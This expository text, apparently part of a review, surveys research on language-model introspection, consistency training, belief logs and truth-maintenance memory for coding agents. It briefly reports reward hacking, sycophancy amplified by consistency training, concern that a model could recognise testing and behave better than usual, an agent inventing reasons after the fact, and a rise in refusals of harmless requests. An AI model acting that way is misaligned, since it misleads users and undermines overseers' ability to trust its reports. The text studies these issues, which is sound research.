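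The information a model needs to report on its own internal states may be easy to obtain from its activations. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, injected a disturbance into one of nine sentences and trained a linear probe on the activations at the end of the prompt. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, the probe identified the disturbed sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1%. By the end of the base model's training, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The model's score fell to 37.7% when the researchers moved the injection from the first layer to the seventh.

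The probe was right 37.2% of the time even in an untrained network with random weights, compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled the probe's training labels. An untrained network has no beliefs or self-model. The disturbance leaves a trace because later tokens draw on earlier ones, so its effects spread through the network. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model needn't have any wider access to its own computation to report where the disturbance is.

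OLMo's base model could locate a disturbance before the later training that, according to Macar and colleagues, makes detection reliable. The two findings are compatible because a model choosing among nine sentences doesn't have to judge whether a disturbance occurred, and the later training seems to improve that judgment.

### Predicting one's own answers

Other researchers leave the activations alone and test how well a model knows its own behaviour. Singh and colleagues describe one such study, *Looking Inward* (2024), in which Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own answers. Binder's team compared each model with a second one trained on the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, which suggests that it had information the second lacked.

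Binder and colleagues point out that a model could do this by *self-simulation*. A model asked whether its answer to a question would be an even number could work out the answer internally and then check. This would involve privileged access, because an outsider can't get the model's answer from the question alone, but it wouldn't require the model to represent any of its own states.

Self-simulation resembles how some philosophers think people learn what they believe. On this view, you find out whether you believe it will rain by considering whether it will rain, without looking inward. The coding agent can likewise find out what it believes about the library by thinking about the library. This is a sensible way to get its current belief for a self-check, but on Thursday the agent can't recover the belief it held on Monday just by considering the question again.

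Siyuan Song, Harvey Lederman and colleagues set a stricter test in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025). According to Singh and colleagues, they argue that beating one particular outside model is not enough, and that a self-report should be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. The Belief Dominance reports fail this test, since a small classifier predicts the labels at least as well. Lindsey also cites work by Song and colleagues in which models predicted other models better the more similar they were. A model's advantage in predicting itself was no larger than expected, given that it is most similar to itself.

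Singh and colleagues consider an experiment by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues the most carefully controlled positive result. Plunkett's team trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people, such as which flat to buy. Each person gave random weights to five attributes, which the models could learn only from examples of choices. In a separate context, the models then reported how heavily they weighted each attribute. Their reports correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Without this training, the models couldn't guess the weights.

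The models could not have inferred those weights from the prompt or from earlier answers in the context. However, training may have stored a fact about their preferences alongside the preferences themselves. A model that retrieves such a fact has an accurate self-model in its parameters, but that self-model could become outdated if the preferences changed but the stored fact did not.

A model might also know how confident it is in its answers. Ackerman (2026), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, had models either answer a difficult question or pass it to a simulated teammate, with the aim of maximizing the team's correct answers. A model that knew when it was likely to be wrong would pass those questions to the teammate. The models did this to some extent, but they also relied heavily on how difficult a question looked. After controlling for that, the correlations between their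 decisions and measures of their own uncertainty were about 0.5 at best.

### Asking for the same self-description twice

A developer could ask the agent on Monday to describe how it works and what it believes, then save the answer as the reference for later checks. This would work poorly if the agent described itself differently each time.

de Lima Prestes (2026), in *Simulated Selfhood in LLMs*, gave 21 introspective prompts to five open models without memory and collected 1,050 answers, or ten per prompt from each model. He collected another 2,100 at other *temperatures*. The temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token, and the main set used 0.7. He compared repeated answers by their shared wording, by their closeness in meaning, and by whether a separate language model judged that one followed from or contradicted the other.

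Higher temperatures generally made the self-descriptions drift more, though not for every model and measure. De Lima Prestes calls their stability "conditional and fragile". Ten people rated the consistency of 80 pairs of answers, and their ratings matched the judgements about contradiction much better than shared wording or closeness in meaning. "I keep no beliefs between sessions" and "I keep my beliefs between sessions" share nearly all their words but contradict each other, so a developer comparing two self-descriptions should test for contradiction.

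Lowering the temperature can make a model's self-descriptions more consistent but not more accurate, because a model that always picks the most probable token will repeat a false description as reliably as a true one. A better reference would combine several descriptions from separate sessions and omit any claim on which they disagree. The developer would then have to test the remaining claims against the agent's behaviour, because stable answers can still lack grounding.

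### Knowing what one believed earlier

Detecting a current disturbance and knowing what one believed earlier are different abilities. An agent might notice that its activations are unusual without being able to say what it believed an hour ago, or correctly report its earlier belief without noticing any disturbance. To check its consistency over time, an agent needs to know its earlier belief or have a record of it.

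A model can't use introspection to check whether its beliefs have stayed consistent across sessions, because its activations from earlier sessions are gone. It could in principle do so within one session by consulting its stored keys and values.

In a related experiment, Lindsey showed a model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and replaced its answer with a random word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident. But when he injected the concept of bread into the activations for the earlier sentence, Opus 4.1 more often claimed that it had intended the word, and sometimes invented a reason. Injecting the concept after the word had no similar effect. The model evidently used its internal states from before the answer to judge what it had intended.

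The experiment concerns an intention a few words old, not a belief. It also shows how such a memory can fail, since the model accepted an intention it had never formed when the experimenters changed the stored state it consulted. The effect was strongest slightly past the middle of the network, whereas detecting injected thoughts worked best about two thirds of the way through, so the two abilities probably use different mechanisms.

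Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested a longer delay. According to Macar and colleagues, Pearson-Vogel's team injected a concept into a Qwen model only during the first turn of a conversation and asked about it in the second, so any detection had to rely on stored states. The model reported the injection 0.3% of the time by default, but 39.9% of the time when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work. This shows that an earlier disturbance can affect a later report. Lederman and Mahowald caution that information can persist in the stored states without the model recognising it as something that happened to it.

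Ackerman tested whether models know what they answered earlier. He told a model that its previous answer was wrong, without showing it the answer, and asked for a different one. A model that knew what it had said would always avoid repeating it. In a comparison condition, he said only that the answer had been lost. Of the models tested, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed an ability on both sets of questions that simpler strategies couldn't explain. Since the earlier answer wasn't in the context, the models had to predict what they would have said. This is self-simulation again, and it would give the wrong result if the model's belief had changed since the earlier answer.

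None of these experiments compares a model's report of an earlier belief, since changed by new evidence, with a measurement taken when the model still held it. The developer could run such a test on the coding agent. While the agent believes that the library is safe, the developer asks a copy of it for its credence, and the copy answers 0.85. The original agent never sees the question or the number. It then watches a test crash, and its credence falls to 0.30. The developer now asks the original what credence it would have given before the crash.

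An answer near 0.85 would be accurate, but another model reading the same transcript might reconstruct it equally well. The developer would have to ask other models the same question and check whether the agent came closer to its own earlier credence than they did. Changing the agent's stored states from before the crash, as Lindsey did with the word "bread", would then help show whether its answer depended on them. Errors would be useful too, since an answer of 0.50 might mean that the agent's present doubt was affecting its account of the past. A self-check based on that answer would find a fall of 0.20 instead of the real 0.55.

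## How does a self-check differ from keeping a log and from training?

If the harness had recorded the agent's credence of 0.85 before the test crashed, nobody would have needed to ask the agent what it used to believe. A log preserves the past more reliably than any memory that researchers have found inside a model. Developers can also train a model until it contradicts itself less often. Either measure might seem to make a self-check unnecessary, but they do different things about the library:

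| | Log | Training | Self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reads | The agent's messages, code and tool calls | Answers to many practice questions, with a score for each | Thursday's lock and the stored belief from Monday |
| When it acts | All week, as the agent works | Before release, or between two versions of the model | On Thursday, before the agent hands over its code |
| What it changes | Nothing in the agent | The weights, and so every later session | The code or the note, or neither if it only raises a flag |
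| Who sees the result | Anyone who opens the file | The model's developers, mostly as average scores | The agent, and the user if there is a flag |
| What it cannot detect | Any conflict, until someone compares two entries | A lapse in this particular session | A change in a belief that the self-model lacks, or an error present on both days |

### From recorded sentences to recorded beliefs

The transcripts of the two sessions contain the sentence "the library is thread-safe" and, three days later, code that uses a lock. A reader still has to interpret the lock, which could reflect doubt, ordinary caution or a style the agent copied from another file. The agent's written reasoning may help, but Chalmers warns that such reasoning often misdescribes the internal process and probably leaves out important beliefs and goals.

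The thought log he proposes would do this interpretation in advance. His sample log for a chess game lists goals and actions as well as judgements with credences, and one for the coding agent on Thursday might read:

- Goal: the import job finishes without corrupting data.
- Judgement (credence 0.2): the library is thread-safe.
- Goal: only one thread calls the library at a time.
- Action: put a lock around every call.

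Chalmers also cites a more exact format from David Lewis, in which an entry gives the attitude, its degree, the time, a sentence, and the context that fixes what the sentence means. For example, if the project switched to a new release on Wednesday, "the library is thread-safe" expresses one claim on Monday and another on Thursday, so an agent can accept the first and reject the second without contradicting itself.

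A complete log of an agent's beliefs might never end. Someone who believes p arguably also has a dormant belief in "p or q" for every q, so if the agent believes that the library is safe, it would also believe that the library is safe or the moon is made of cheese. Chalmers suggests logging only active attitudes, logging only the most significant ones, or letting people search for attitudes that meet some criterion. A log of active attitudes might have no entry about the library for Tuesday, when the agent was working on the user interface, in which case it couldn't show when the belief changed. A search could cover Tuesday, but somebody would have to think to search for that belief.

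A second obstacle is that we have no complete *psychosemantic* theory, which would explain what makes an internal state represent one thing and not another. Many existing theories appeal to information or to use. On an information theory, a pattern of activity represents unsafe code if it reliably occurs when the model reads unsafe code. On a use theory, the pattern represents unsafe code if it leads to suitable behaviour, such as adding locks. According to Chalmers, many philosophers think neither is enough alone. Information works less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and use often leaves several interpretations open. A pattern that makes the agent add locks might represent "this library is unsafe" or "this reviewer likes locks". He expects partial theories, limited to certain systems or attitudes, to be possible.

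The methods available when Chalmers wrote, in early 2025, could supply parts of a thought log. *Causal tracing* looks for the activations a model needs to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Meng and colleagues used it in 2022 to locate this fact and change it, and the model then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But the method handles one fact at a time, and the change was fragile, since the model didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

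Probes can read whole propositions, such as whether there is a black piece on a certain square of an Othello board. When researchers altered the activity that such a probe reads, a game-playing network changed its moves, so the network was using that information. A standard probe must be trained separately for each proposition, using examples with known answers. Feng and colleagues (2024) partly avoided this by combining probes for names, for countries and for which name goes with which country. Together, these probes produce propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy" that nobody had listed beforehand.

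*Sparse autoencoders* are even more open-ended. They re-encode a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers. Almost all of these are zero, and many of the others correspond to recognisable concepts. The largest one that Templeton and colleagues (2024) applied to Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million units, with about 100 active at a time. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, although Claude itself did the interpreting. One unit reportedly responds to unsafe code. A log built this way could record that this concept was active while the agent wrote the lock, but not whether the agent believed the library was unsafe or was only considering the possibility.

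### What a log lacks

Suppose a thought log accurately recorded a credence of 0.9 in the library's safety on Monday and 0.2 on Thursday. Nothing in the log would mark the two entries as a conflict. A person or program would have to find them, check that both concern the same release, and look for evidence that arrived in between. Finding them is hard because a log of 10,000 entries contains nearly 50 million pairs. A self-check has fewer pairs to consider, since it starts from one new output and looks only for earlier entries that bear on it.

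The same log can be used for a self-check or an outside audit. If the harness compares the entries on Thursday and gives the agent the result, the log serves as the agent's self-model. An auditor who compares them a month later finds the conflict after the code has shipped.

A log can also be more trustworthy than the agent's notes. The agent may rewrite a note to fit its present view, which removes the evidence that its view changed. It can't rewrite a log that only the harness can write to.

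### How training can reward a contradiction

Developers usually train a model in one of two ways. In supervised training, they raise the probability of the example answer y to each question x in a dataset D:

maximise over θ: Σ log p_θ(y | x), for all (x, y) in D

Here θ stands for the model's weights. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer ŷ, and training raises the expected reward for it:

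maximise over θ: Σ E[reward(x, ŷ)], for all x in D

Each term in either sum contains one question and one answer, so no term depends on whether two answers agree. In the MSG example from Pres and colleagues, each of the two contradictory answers therefore earns a high reward on its own.

Suppose one developer writes that the library is surely safe, another writes that it is surely unsafe, and the people rating the answers like agreement. If the model agrees with both developers, its answers might score 0.9 each, or 1.8 in total. Giving both the same answer means disagreeing with one of them, and the total might then be 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5, so training would favour the contradictory answers.

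To prevent this, Pres and colleagues propose adding a term for consistency:

maximise over θ: L(θ) + λ · E[φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)]

L is the usual objective, φ is the consistency function, and λ is the weight given to consistency. Because φ is −1 for a contradiction, the contradictory pair now scores 1.8 − λ, while the consistent pair still scores 1.5. Training favours the consistent pair once λ is greater than 0.3. The usual objective stays in the formula to discourage evasive answers.

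Ordinary training doesn't always reward contradictions. If the reward depended only on the truth, two contradictory answers could not both earn it. Pres and colleagues also accept that consistency may emerge from ordinary training at scale if the data cover enough cases. But they point out that models still contradict themselves, even though developers have probably used nearly all the data they can easily get.

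### Training for consistent answers

Akyürek and colleagues were already training models for factual coherence in 2024. A simpler method, which *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) describes, doesn't need a scoring function. A developer takes a plain question, samples the model's own answer y, and trains the model to give the same answer to variants of the question:

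loss = −Σ log p_θ(y | x), for all variants x

If the model answers "yes" to "Is the library thread-safe?", it also learns to answer "yes" when the user adds that they have heard otherwise. Another version trains the model to have similar activations for the plain question and its variants.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compared training on answers with training on activations. Both reduced sycophancy by similar amounts. Training on answers protected better against *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. Training on activations had almost no effect on how often the model refused harmless requests.

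Because the model's own answer is the target, this method can also spread a mistake. If the model wrongly calls the library safe when asked plainly, it will learn to say so in more situations. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, found a related problem in models with deliberately induced faults. Consistency training suppressed some faults, including *reward hacking* (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), but amplified others, especially sycophancy.

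The two results on sycophancy probably differ because the procedures hold different things constant. A plain question contains no opinion for the model to agree with, so copying the plain answer works against flattery. If every version of a question contains the user's opinion, an answer that agrees with the user is already consistent, and training can reinforce it. Africa and Mani similarly conclude that the effect depends on which behaviours stay stable across the variations used in training. They caution that artificially induced faults may not represent natural ones.

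### Changing the description or the behaviour

Consistency training can also make a model's behaviour and its statements about itself agree. Suppose a model says that it adds locks only for libraries it considers unsafe, but it often adds them for safe ones too. Pres and colleagues distinguish two ways to remove the mismatch. *Self-description* training changes the statement, so that the model says it also adds locks as a precaution. *Self-alignment* training changes the behaviour, so that the model stops adding locks for libraries it considers safe.

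*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) tested both. In one experiment, a model learned to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. For half of the coins, the training data also stated the probability. For the rest, the data contained only sequences of flips, and the model learned to produce realistic flips but couldn't state the probability.

The researchers then rewarded the model for stating a probability that made its own flips likely. If it produced seven heads in ten flips, a stated probability of 0.7 would score a log-likelihood of −6.1, and 0.5 would score −6.9. They trained on 40 of the flips-only coins and held back the other ten. On those ten, the R² between the stated probabilities and the model's own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64. An R² of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than always naming the average. A comparison model trained on the true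 probabilities of all the other coins reached 0.62, so training on the model's own flips worked about as well.

The second experiment used requests that a model might refuse. Llama 3.1 8B described in two or three sentences how it handled a type of request, such as requests for hate speech, and separately answered requests of that type. Copies of the same model, each told to follow a different ethical theory, judged whether the answers matched the description.

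Another model, Gemini, read the descriptions and wrote new requests that Llama should refuse if the descriptions were accurate. Llama refused 36% of these requests before self-description training and 92% afterwards. It still complied with 99% of the requests that, according to its descriptions, it would accept.

Training the behaviour instead cut the success rate of harmful requests on a safety test from 15.0% to 0.5%. It also raised refusals of ordinary, non-toxic requests from 1% to 10%, which the researchers call a small shift but many users would notice. The descriptions also became less useful, as Gemini predicted Llama's refusals less accurately with them than without them. Training the behaviour and the descriptions together reduced the success rate of harmful requests to 3.5% and made the descriptions a good guide to the behaviour.

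When Pres and colleagues optimised for consistency without further safeguards, the model often settled on the description "be safe" for every situation. This can be accurate by the model's own standard of safety, but it doesn't help anyone predict what the model will do. The researchers added more structured questions and extra rewards to prevent this. They also expect the method to miss rare behaviours, because training can correct a description only on cases that appear in the samples. If a model locks safe libraries once in a thousand sessions, its description could still omit this after training.

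### Training a model to state its confidence

A stated confidence is a simple self-description, since it predicts how often the model's answer will be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, to give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

reward = a − (q − a)²

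The second term is the Brier score, used as a penalty. If the answer is right with probability p and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest when q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, stating a confidence of 0.7 gives an expected reward of 0.49, while stating certainty gives 0.40. With the penalty alone, the model could give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence and avoid any penalty.

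On questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained only to be correct. Accuracy was about the same, at 62.1% and 63.0%. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the gap was 0.10 instead of 0.26. On subjects outside the first model's training, the gap was 0.21, which is still large but smaller than the 0.46 of the model trained only to be correct.

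This reward also scores one answer at a time. A model might call the library safe with confidence 0.8 in one session and unsafe with confidence 0.7 in another. Those confidences add up to 1.5, but they should total no more than 1. Damani and colleagues found that such totals clustered around 1 on the kind of question used in training and exceeded 1 on others. They acknowledge that the trained model may still give high confidence to several contradictory answers.

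### A consistent model can miss its own lapses

In the *Self-CTRL* experiments, the model wrote its description without seeing the behaviour, and behaved without seeing the description. A separate scorer compared the two during training but played no part afterwards. The model's descriptions and behaviour could therefore become more consistent without the model ever comparing them, so an improvement does not show that the model can notice if they later diverge.

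Training doesn't cover every cause of a lapse either. A summary might drop a condition from Monday's answer, or a note might fail to load. The agent's weights would be unchanged, and it might answer sensibly from the context it had. To notice the lapse, it would have to compare its answer with something that still contained the condition.

A developer can test an agent's self-check by planting contradictions, for example by changing one of its notes and counting how often it reports the mismatch. Suppose one model contradicts itself in 2% of sessions and never detects it. Another contradicts itself in 10% of sessions but detects nine out of ten cases, which leaves 1% of sessions with an undetected contradiction. A test that counts only contradictions would rank the first model higher, although the second leaves users with fewer undetected errors.

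Training could teach a model to make the comparison by rewarding it for reporting planted contradictions and penalising false alarms. Pres and colleagues also suggest that strong pressure to be consistent might lead a model to form a stable representation of itself, because one such representation is more compact than many separate rules linking behaviour to descriptions. They note that some researchers worry that a model might use this representation to recognise when people are testing it and behave better than usual. They report no experiment on whether the representation would form. Even if it did, it would be stored in the weights and describe what the model generally does, so it wouldn't contain what one instance concluded about one library on Monday.

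### The full loop

A working self-check needs more than the comparison, because it has to run again and again. For the lock on Thursday, the loop could go as follows:

1. The agent drafts the code.
2. The harness questions copies of the agent to get its present credence c that the library is safe.
3. It fetches the earlier credence r from the self-model.
4. It looks for a mismatch, meaning a difference |c − r| greater than some threshold τ.
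5. If there is one, it looks for evidence or an argument that justifies the change.
6. It lets the code through, flags the change or attempts a repair.
7. It updates the self-model for the next check.

The threshold has to allow for random variation. In the earlier example, with ten independent readings averaged on each day, the difference had a standard deviation of about 0.04, so a threshold of 0.15 would rarely cause a false alarm.

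The last step is the hardest to get right because the next comparison uses the self-model as its standard. If the self-model changes whenever the belief changes, r always equals c and the system never finds a mismatch. This happens if the harness asks the agent on Thursday what it has always thought about the library, and the agent works out an answer from its present view. It also happens if a memory system overwrites each old belief with the latest one before the comparison.

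Updating only after each comparison helps detect sudden changes but not gradual ones. Suppose the agent's credence falls from 0.90 by 0.05 per session, with no new evidence. Each comparison shows a difference of 0.05, well under the threshold. After 14 sessions the credence is 0.20, and the system has flagged nothing.

A frozen self-model has the opposite fault. If r stays at 0.90, the system catches the gradual fall in the fourth session, when the credence reaches 0.70. But if two tests crash and the agent correctly lowers its credence to 0.20, the system flags that too, and flags it again at every later check. Users would probably start to ignore the warnings, or the agent might return to its old belief to avoid being flagged.

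A compromise is to move the self-model part of the way towards the present belief after each check:

new r = r + α(c − r), with α between 0 and 1

If the credence falls by δ per session, the difference between c and r settles at δ/α. With δ = 0.05, the difference approaches 0.25 when α = 0.2, which triggers a flag, but never exceeds 0.10 when α = 0.5, so the fall isn't flagged. Adjusting α changes how fast a belief must move before the system flags it, but doesn't make the system better at flagging the right changes.

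### Keeping the reasons with the belief

The system can tell justified changes from unjustified ones if it also records the evidence and the likelihoods that the agent assigned before each test. The harness can then apply Bayes's rule to r and that evidence to get the credence c*, compare c with c*, and store c* as the new reference.

Storing c would bring back the problem of gradual drift, because each small unexplained change would become part of the standard for the next check. Storing c* moves the standard only as far as the recorded reasons justify.

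The table applies the three kinds of self-model to four cases. It uses a threshold of 0.15 and the likelihoods from the earlier example, in which one crash lowers a credence from 0.9 to 0.6 and a second lowers it to 0.2.

| What happens after Monday | Self-model follows every change | Frozen self-model | Self-model with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence; credence slips to 0.2 over 14 sessions | No flag | Flag from the fourth session | Flag from the fourth session |
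| Two crashes; credence falls to 0.2 | No flag | False alarm | No flag |
| One crash; credence falls to 0.2 | No flag | Flag for a change of 0.7 | Flag for the unexplained 0.4 |
| One crash; credence stays at 0.9 | No flag | No flag | Flag for a missing change of 0.3 |

Only the self-model with reasons catches the last case, in which the agent ignored a crash.

The method depends on honest and complete records. If the agent rereads code and finds an argument about the shared buffer but doesn't write it down, the result will be a false alarm. The agent could also invent a reason afterwards, since a language model can usually produce a plausible explanation for whatever it believes. The harness can guard against this by accepting only reasons based on something logged before the change, such as Wednesday's test output. A protected log is especially useful here, because the agent can't add a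 convenient test result to it later.

Even if a test result is genuine, something else may have changed the agent's belief. Chalmers proposes extending thought logging with *reason logging*, which would link an earlier attitude to a later one whenever the first played a substantial part in forming the second. The link would record what caused a change, but the system would still have to judge whether that cause was a good reason. If the agent lowered its credence because an impatient user kept insisting that the library was unsafe, the log could record this correctly, but the change would still be drift.

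## Can a system find and repair its own contradictions?

If a system's self-model stores reasons along with beliefs, the system can distinguish revision from drift and, when a reason fails, look up every belief that depended on it. Jon Doyle built a program on this idea in 1979 and called it a *truth maintenance system*. It stores each belief with its justifications, which are the other beliefs or observations that support it, and keeps the belief only while at least one justification holds.

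### Withdrawing what a reason supported

Suppose the coding agent holds three beliefs about the library:

1. Release 4 is thread-safe, according to the release notes.
2. The project uses release 4, according to its configuration file.
3. The project's copy is thread-safe, because of beliefs 1 and 2.

On Wednesday a colleague edits the configuration file and moves the project to release 5. Belief 2 no longer has a justification, so the system withdraws it, along with belief 3, which rested on it. Belief 1 stays because nothing about release 4 has changed. Belief 3 may still be true. The agent has no evidence that release 5 is unsafe, but it no longer has a reason to think the project's copy is safe. If it had also recorded a clean stress test of release 5, belief 3 would still have a justification and would stay.

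A search for contradictions would have missed this, because "the project uses release 5" and "the project's copy is thread-safe" can both be true. Doyle's system follows the *foundations approach*, in which a rational agent holds a belief if and only if it has a satisfactory reason for it. In the *coherence approach*, an agent may keep any belief that fits its other beliefs, and should change as few as possible. The belief-revision postulates are usually classed with the coherence approach, under which the agent could keep belief 3.

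Stored reasons help less when a conclusion turns out to be wrong. If a stress test shows that the project's copy is unsafe while beliefs 1 and 2 still stand, the justifications narrow the possible errors to those two beliefs but, like the belief-revision postulates, don't determine which to give up. *PACMI* (2026), a memory design for agents, describes a 1986 variant by Johan de Kleer that labels each belief with the sets of assumptions that support it. An agent using this variant could postpone the choice and work out what follows if the release notes are wrong and what follows if the configuration file is out of date.

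### Repair at the lowest cost

A language model has no list of justifications for its answers, so the early systems that repaired those answers used constraints between them and made the changes that carried the smallest penalty.

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, added a memory to a question-answering model called Macaw. Each entry contains a sentence, a label of true or false, and a weight based on the model's confidence. Constraints such as "if X is a bird, X is not a fish" also have weights. A *weighted MaxSAT solver*, a program that finds the best compromise among conflicting requirements, then chooses the labels with the lowest total cost:

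cost = weights of the answers it overturns + weights of the constraints it breaks

For example, suppose an agent believes that a parser is thread-safe (weight 0.7) and that it keeps global state (0.8), but also has a constraint that nothing with global state is thread-safe (0.9). A solver that gives up the lowest total weight will drop the first belief, for a total of 0.7. Now suppose the agent also firmly believes that the manual recommends the parser for web servers and that other projects call it without locks, and two weak constraints (0.3 each) count these as signs of thread safety. Dropping the first belief would now violate both weak constraints, for a total of 1.3, so the solver instead concludes that the parser has no global state, for a total of 0.8. If the code plainly contains a global variable, the repair has replaced a true belief with a false one.

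BeliefBank made a mistake of this kind. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats catch mice and have tails. Several weak constraints together outweighed the correct answer, so the solver changed it to "a rat is a cat".

On average, though, the repairs made the system's answers much more accurate. Kassner and colleagues tested 12,525 sentences about 85 animals and plants, with 2,612 constraints. They measured accuracy with *F1*, which falls when a model accepts false sentences or rejects true ones. The solver raised F1 from 69.3 to 85.8. Giving Macaw relevant earlier answers as context, without the solver, raised it to 79.5, and using both methods raised it to 86.6.

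Macaw's tendency to accept false sentences explains much of this gain. It accepted about 98% of the true sentences, but only about 54% of the sentences it accepted were true. For instance, it accepted that a poodle is a bathroom, and that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. Constraints that rule out belonging to two incompatible categories are well suited to removing such errors. People had also selected and checked many of the constraints, so the solver added human knowledge to the model's answers as well as making them consistent with each other.

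*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) replaces the human constraints with a second model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. If the first model answers that a sparrow is a bird and that birds have feet, but denies that sparrows have feet, the second can estimate the conflict without a written rule. The system, ConCoRD, then uses a solver to override weaker answers with more confident and better supported ones. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how much weight the solver gives to the original answers compared with the estimated relations.

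The smaller of the two Macaw models tested was more consistent but less accurate with hand-made constraints than with estimated ones. Its consistency was 93.4% with the hand-made constraints and 92.0% with the estimated ones, while its F1 was 86.2 and 91.4, respectively. The inference model may have found relations that the hand-made list lacked.

*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes REFLEX, a system in which the same model supplies both the answers and the constraints. The system prompts the model for reasons that would support each possible answer, checks whether the model rates them as true, and repeats this for the reasons themselves. This produces a *belief graph* that averages over 350 sentences per question, which a solver then repairs. In one example, the model accepted both "giraffes give live birth" and "spiders give live birth", with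 higher confidence in the claim about spiders. The solver used the reasons in the graph to reject that claim.

| System | Source of the constraints | Accuracy measure, before and after | Consistency, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank | People | 69.3 → 85.8 (F1) | 72.5% → 96.0% |
| ConCoRD | A separate inference model | 83.1 → 91.4 (F1) | 83.5% → 92.0% |
| REFLEX | The same model | 79.4 → 79.9 (% correct) | 87.0% → 96.1% |

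REFLEX became much more consistent but hardly more accurate. On two further sets of questions, its accuracy rose from 74.0% to 75.0% on one and fell from 80.2% to 80.0% on the other. The table suggests that repairs improve accuracy more when they use information from outside the model, but the tests differ too much to establish this. For example, REFLEX answered multiple-choice questions, where a tendency to say yes to everything does less harm.

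REFLEX's mistakes fit the same explanation. The model correctly denied that river deltas could always provide fresh water. But it strongly believed that deltas are water reservoirs and that reservoirs could always provide fresh water, so the solver overturned the correct answer. In a manual analysis of 50 wrong answers, false beliefs that the solver failed to correct contributed to about 30%, and missing rules to another 30% or so. (An answer could have several causes.)

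### Contradictions in an agent's memory

An agent working on a project has to update its memory as the project changes, whereas facts about giraffes rarely change. Several designs from 2026 return to Doyle's idea for this reason. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that publish software and other items and remember which ones have passed verification, to avoid repeating every check.

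In one simulated history, a software library depends on a machine-learning model, which depends on a signing key. All three pass their checks. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that the key has been revoked, and six sessions after that, the user asks the agent to publish the library. The agent's memory still contains an accurate record that the library passed. The user mentioned only the key in the first message and only the library in the second, so a search for either may not bring up the other.

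When the memory stored separate facts, the agent published 62% of the items that had failed because of something they depended on. The rate was 55% when the failure was one step away and 71% when it was three or more steps away. When the agent and the model that maintains the memory were both shown all of it, the overall rate was still 25%.

The proposed solution, Tether, adds one field to each recorded verdict, listing the exact version of each item the verdict depends on. The model fills in this field when it records the verdict, while the evidence is still in view. Later, ordinary code follows these links through the entire memory. If anything a passing verdict depends on, directly or indirectly, has failed or has a newer version, the code presents the verdict as unsettled, and the agent can run the check again. As in Doyle's system, losing support doesn't turn a pass into a fail.

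With Tether, the agent published 0.3% of the affected items and ran 37% fewer checks than an agent that checked everything. Discarding all verdicts after any failure was just as safe but took 32% more checks than Tether. With existing memory systems, the agent had to trade safety against effort. It published 42% of the affected items with Mem0. With A-Mem and Graphiti it published about 9%, but only because it rechecked most items (0.86 and 0.83 checks per item, respectively).

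Tether depends on the model recording the links correctly. When the user stated a dependency alongside the verdict, the model captured 99.8% of the links. When the dependency and the verdict came in separate sessions, the agent published between 9.4% and 22.1% of the affected items. Real projects are often like the second case. For example, a coding agent might check a library on Monday and learn on Tuesday what that library depends on.

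Other designs have the same bottleneck. A computer can easily follow the dependencies between statements, but identifying them in ordinary conversation still takes a language model's judgement. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) describes a verifier that checks at each turn whether a model's next output is still supported by what the conversation has established. Given the true dependencies, the verifier found every item affected by a withdrawal, directly or indirectly, and withdrawing an item took less than a microsecond. *PACMI* describes a truth maintenance system over natural-language memory, but annotations supply the dependencies in its benchmark. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) warns that wrong judgements about dependencies can cause missed or unnecessary revisions.

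If two entries contradict each other, the system needs a rule for choosing between them. The simplest is *last write wins*, which keeps the newer entry. *Not All Memories Are Equal* (2026) gives priority first to a team's memory over an individual's, then to an entry that is still valid over an outdated one, and finally to the more recently maintained entry. Under this rule, a team record that the library is unsafe would override one agent's newer note that it is safe.

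Recency is a poor guide if the newer source is less reliable. Suppose a stress test crashes on Tuesday and a developer remarks on Wednesday that the library is "probably fine". A last-write-wins rule keeps the remark because it is newer. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) compares this rule with a Bayesian update that changes a stored credence as evidence arrives. The two tied on part of a standard benchmark because it rarely contains contradictory evidence from unreliable sources. The Bayesian method did better on a benchmark with contradictions and outdated information once it also had an estimate of each observation's reliability, based on how confidently someone had worded it. Wording is an imperfect guide to reliability, because people can be confidently wrong and a crash log contains no expressions of confidence.

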